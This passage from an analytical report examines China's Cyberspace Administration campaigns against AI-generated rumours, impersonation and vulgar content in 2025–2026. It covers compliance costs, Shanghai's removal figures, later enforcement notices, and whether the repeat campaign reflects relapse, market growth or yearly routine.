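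The state also has a motive to be lenient with large AI companies. In a November review, the CAC's magazine celebrated a core AI industry worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, with more than 6,600 companies. But the contrast in treatment doesn't prove favouritism, because officials may have penalised some large companies without announcing it. In November the CAC said it had also acted against platforms with serious impersonation problems, but it didn't name them.

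The third explanation is that campaigns make up for small permanent staffs. The CAC doesn't seem to publish how many people work on AI enforcement, so the evidence is indirect. Platforms did most of the removals in Shanghai, the city's market regulator pays a contractor to look for AI misuse, and the cyberspace office there took more than two years to issue its first penalties under the 2023 rules. This would fit an agency that has too few inspectors or one that prefers platforms to bear the cost. Better detection may not be enough to prevent relapse, since polluting plants relapsed even though automatic monitors could show the government that emissions were rising again.

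These accounts are compatible, since officials could be strict about political content, lenient with large companies and short of inspectors at the same time. To test for leniency, researchers would need to compare penalties for the same violation at large and small companies, as Shen and colleagues did for pollution. The CAC's published cases are too few and too vague for that comparison.

### What compliance costs

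There is little direct evidence of what the campaign cost companies, but one expense can be roughly estimated. For the security assessment, a company has to check by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of training data and 1,000 of the model's answers. At a minute each, that is about 83 hours for a model trained on one type of data, or two weeks' work for one person. Writing the test questions, maintaining the keyword list and paying people to monitor the service would cost much more. A large company can spread these costs over many more users than a small one.

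Delay may be worse for a start-up, which can't open its chatbot to the public during the roughly two months that filing takes in Beijing. But that delay comes from the permanent rules, so the campaign delays only companies that would otherwise have launched without filing.

Some small operators have dropped AI. In Shanghai, five websites had to remove AI functions in 2025, and it isn't known how many later filed and restored them. Nationally, newcomers have kept arriving, and the number of registered services rose by more than half between June and October 2026. That makes a mass exit unlikely, though the figures leave out operators that gave up before registering.

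*Benefits and costs of campaign-style environmental implementation* (Pan and Hong, 2022) uses data from 500 cities to estimate that the central environmental inspections reduced water pollution by 20.7%, then puts a value on the benefits and costs. A similar study of AI enforcement would first need an estimate of how much harm the campaign prevented.

### Shanghai in July and the months after the campaign

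Activity figures are hard to interpret, as Shanghai's second-phase results show. Between late June and 28 July 2026, the city's platforms removed more than 1.74 million AI-made posts and penalised over 4,200 accounts, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). They removed posts at about half the daily rate of the first phase and penalised accounts at about a third of it.

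The slowdown could mean that the first phase worked and left less to remove. But platforms may also have searched less, or the first-phase total may have included more blocked material. Nationally, the number of accounts nearly doubled in the second phase. If Shanghai had kept up its July pace until September, it would have contributed less than a fifth of that total, compared with more than two-thirds in the first phase. So either other places became much more active or Shanghai sped up in August.

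Enforcement continued after the CAC reported on the second phase in September. On 15 October CCTV reported that the CAC and other departments had begun a campaign against improper marketing and hype involving the military. On 24 November the police published ten cases of AI-made rumours as part of their own campaign. In one case, according to Global Times, a man had used AI to show himself in a police uniform to gain followers.

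The most relevant follow-up is a CAC notice on the use of AI to impersonate public figures, which Xinhua carried on 6 November. It reported that platforms had cleared more than 47,000 pieces of content and acted against 3,961 accounts. Some accounts had cloned celebrities' voices to sell goods, and others had falsely claimed that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. One had shown well-known people in vulgar dances and intimate scenes, almost exactly what the CAC had publicised in September. The summer campaign hadn't ended the practice, but the notice doesn't show whether the same people had come back, new ones had started, or platforms had missed these accounts the first time.

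The government has also been working on permanent rules. According to the CAC's magazine, the national plan for 2026–30 calls for better "long-term mechanisms" for managing online content. The magazine's review of the year since November 2025 lists new rules for the agencies that manage online performers, as well as drafts of a law against online abuse, a regulation on children's internet use and revised rules for internet services. Some of these may predate the campaign. In July the country's main planning agency said it would speed up work on an AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree.

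### Relapse, growth or routine?

The CAC had already targeted many of the same problems in 2025. That June, it said the second phase of its campaign would focus on AI-made rumours and vulgar content, and that it would build a technical monitoring system, Xinhua reported. The CAC targeted both kinds of content again in summer 2026.

The fourfold to sevenfold rise in the first-phase totals could mean that services went back to breaking the rules after the first campaign, but it could also reflect a growing market or a more thorough search. There is no good evidence for or against a relapse. Identifying one would require a count of the services that broke the rules in autumn 2025, after the first campaign ended, and no such count seems to exist.

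The best-supported explanation for the CAC's second campaign is routine. Clear and Bright is a yearly series, both AI campaigns began on 30 April, and enforcement continued between them. In March 2026, six large platforms reported that they had removed over 37,000 videos and suspended more than 3,400 accounts in a month of work on the labelling of AI-made, staged and marketing videos, according to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026). The CAC would probably have run another AI campaign in 2026 even if the first had gone well.

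If Shen and colleagues are right, this regularity could make the campaigns more effective. A large platform that expects inspectors every spring has a reason to keep its filters and review staff through the winter. The threat of inspection matters much less to a user whose only penalty is losing a lewd character that took five minutes to make. Regular campaigns may therefore change how platforms behave without much changing what their users try to make.
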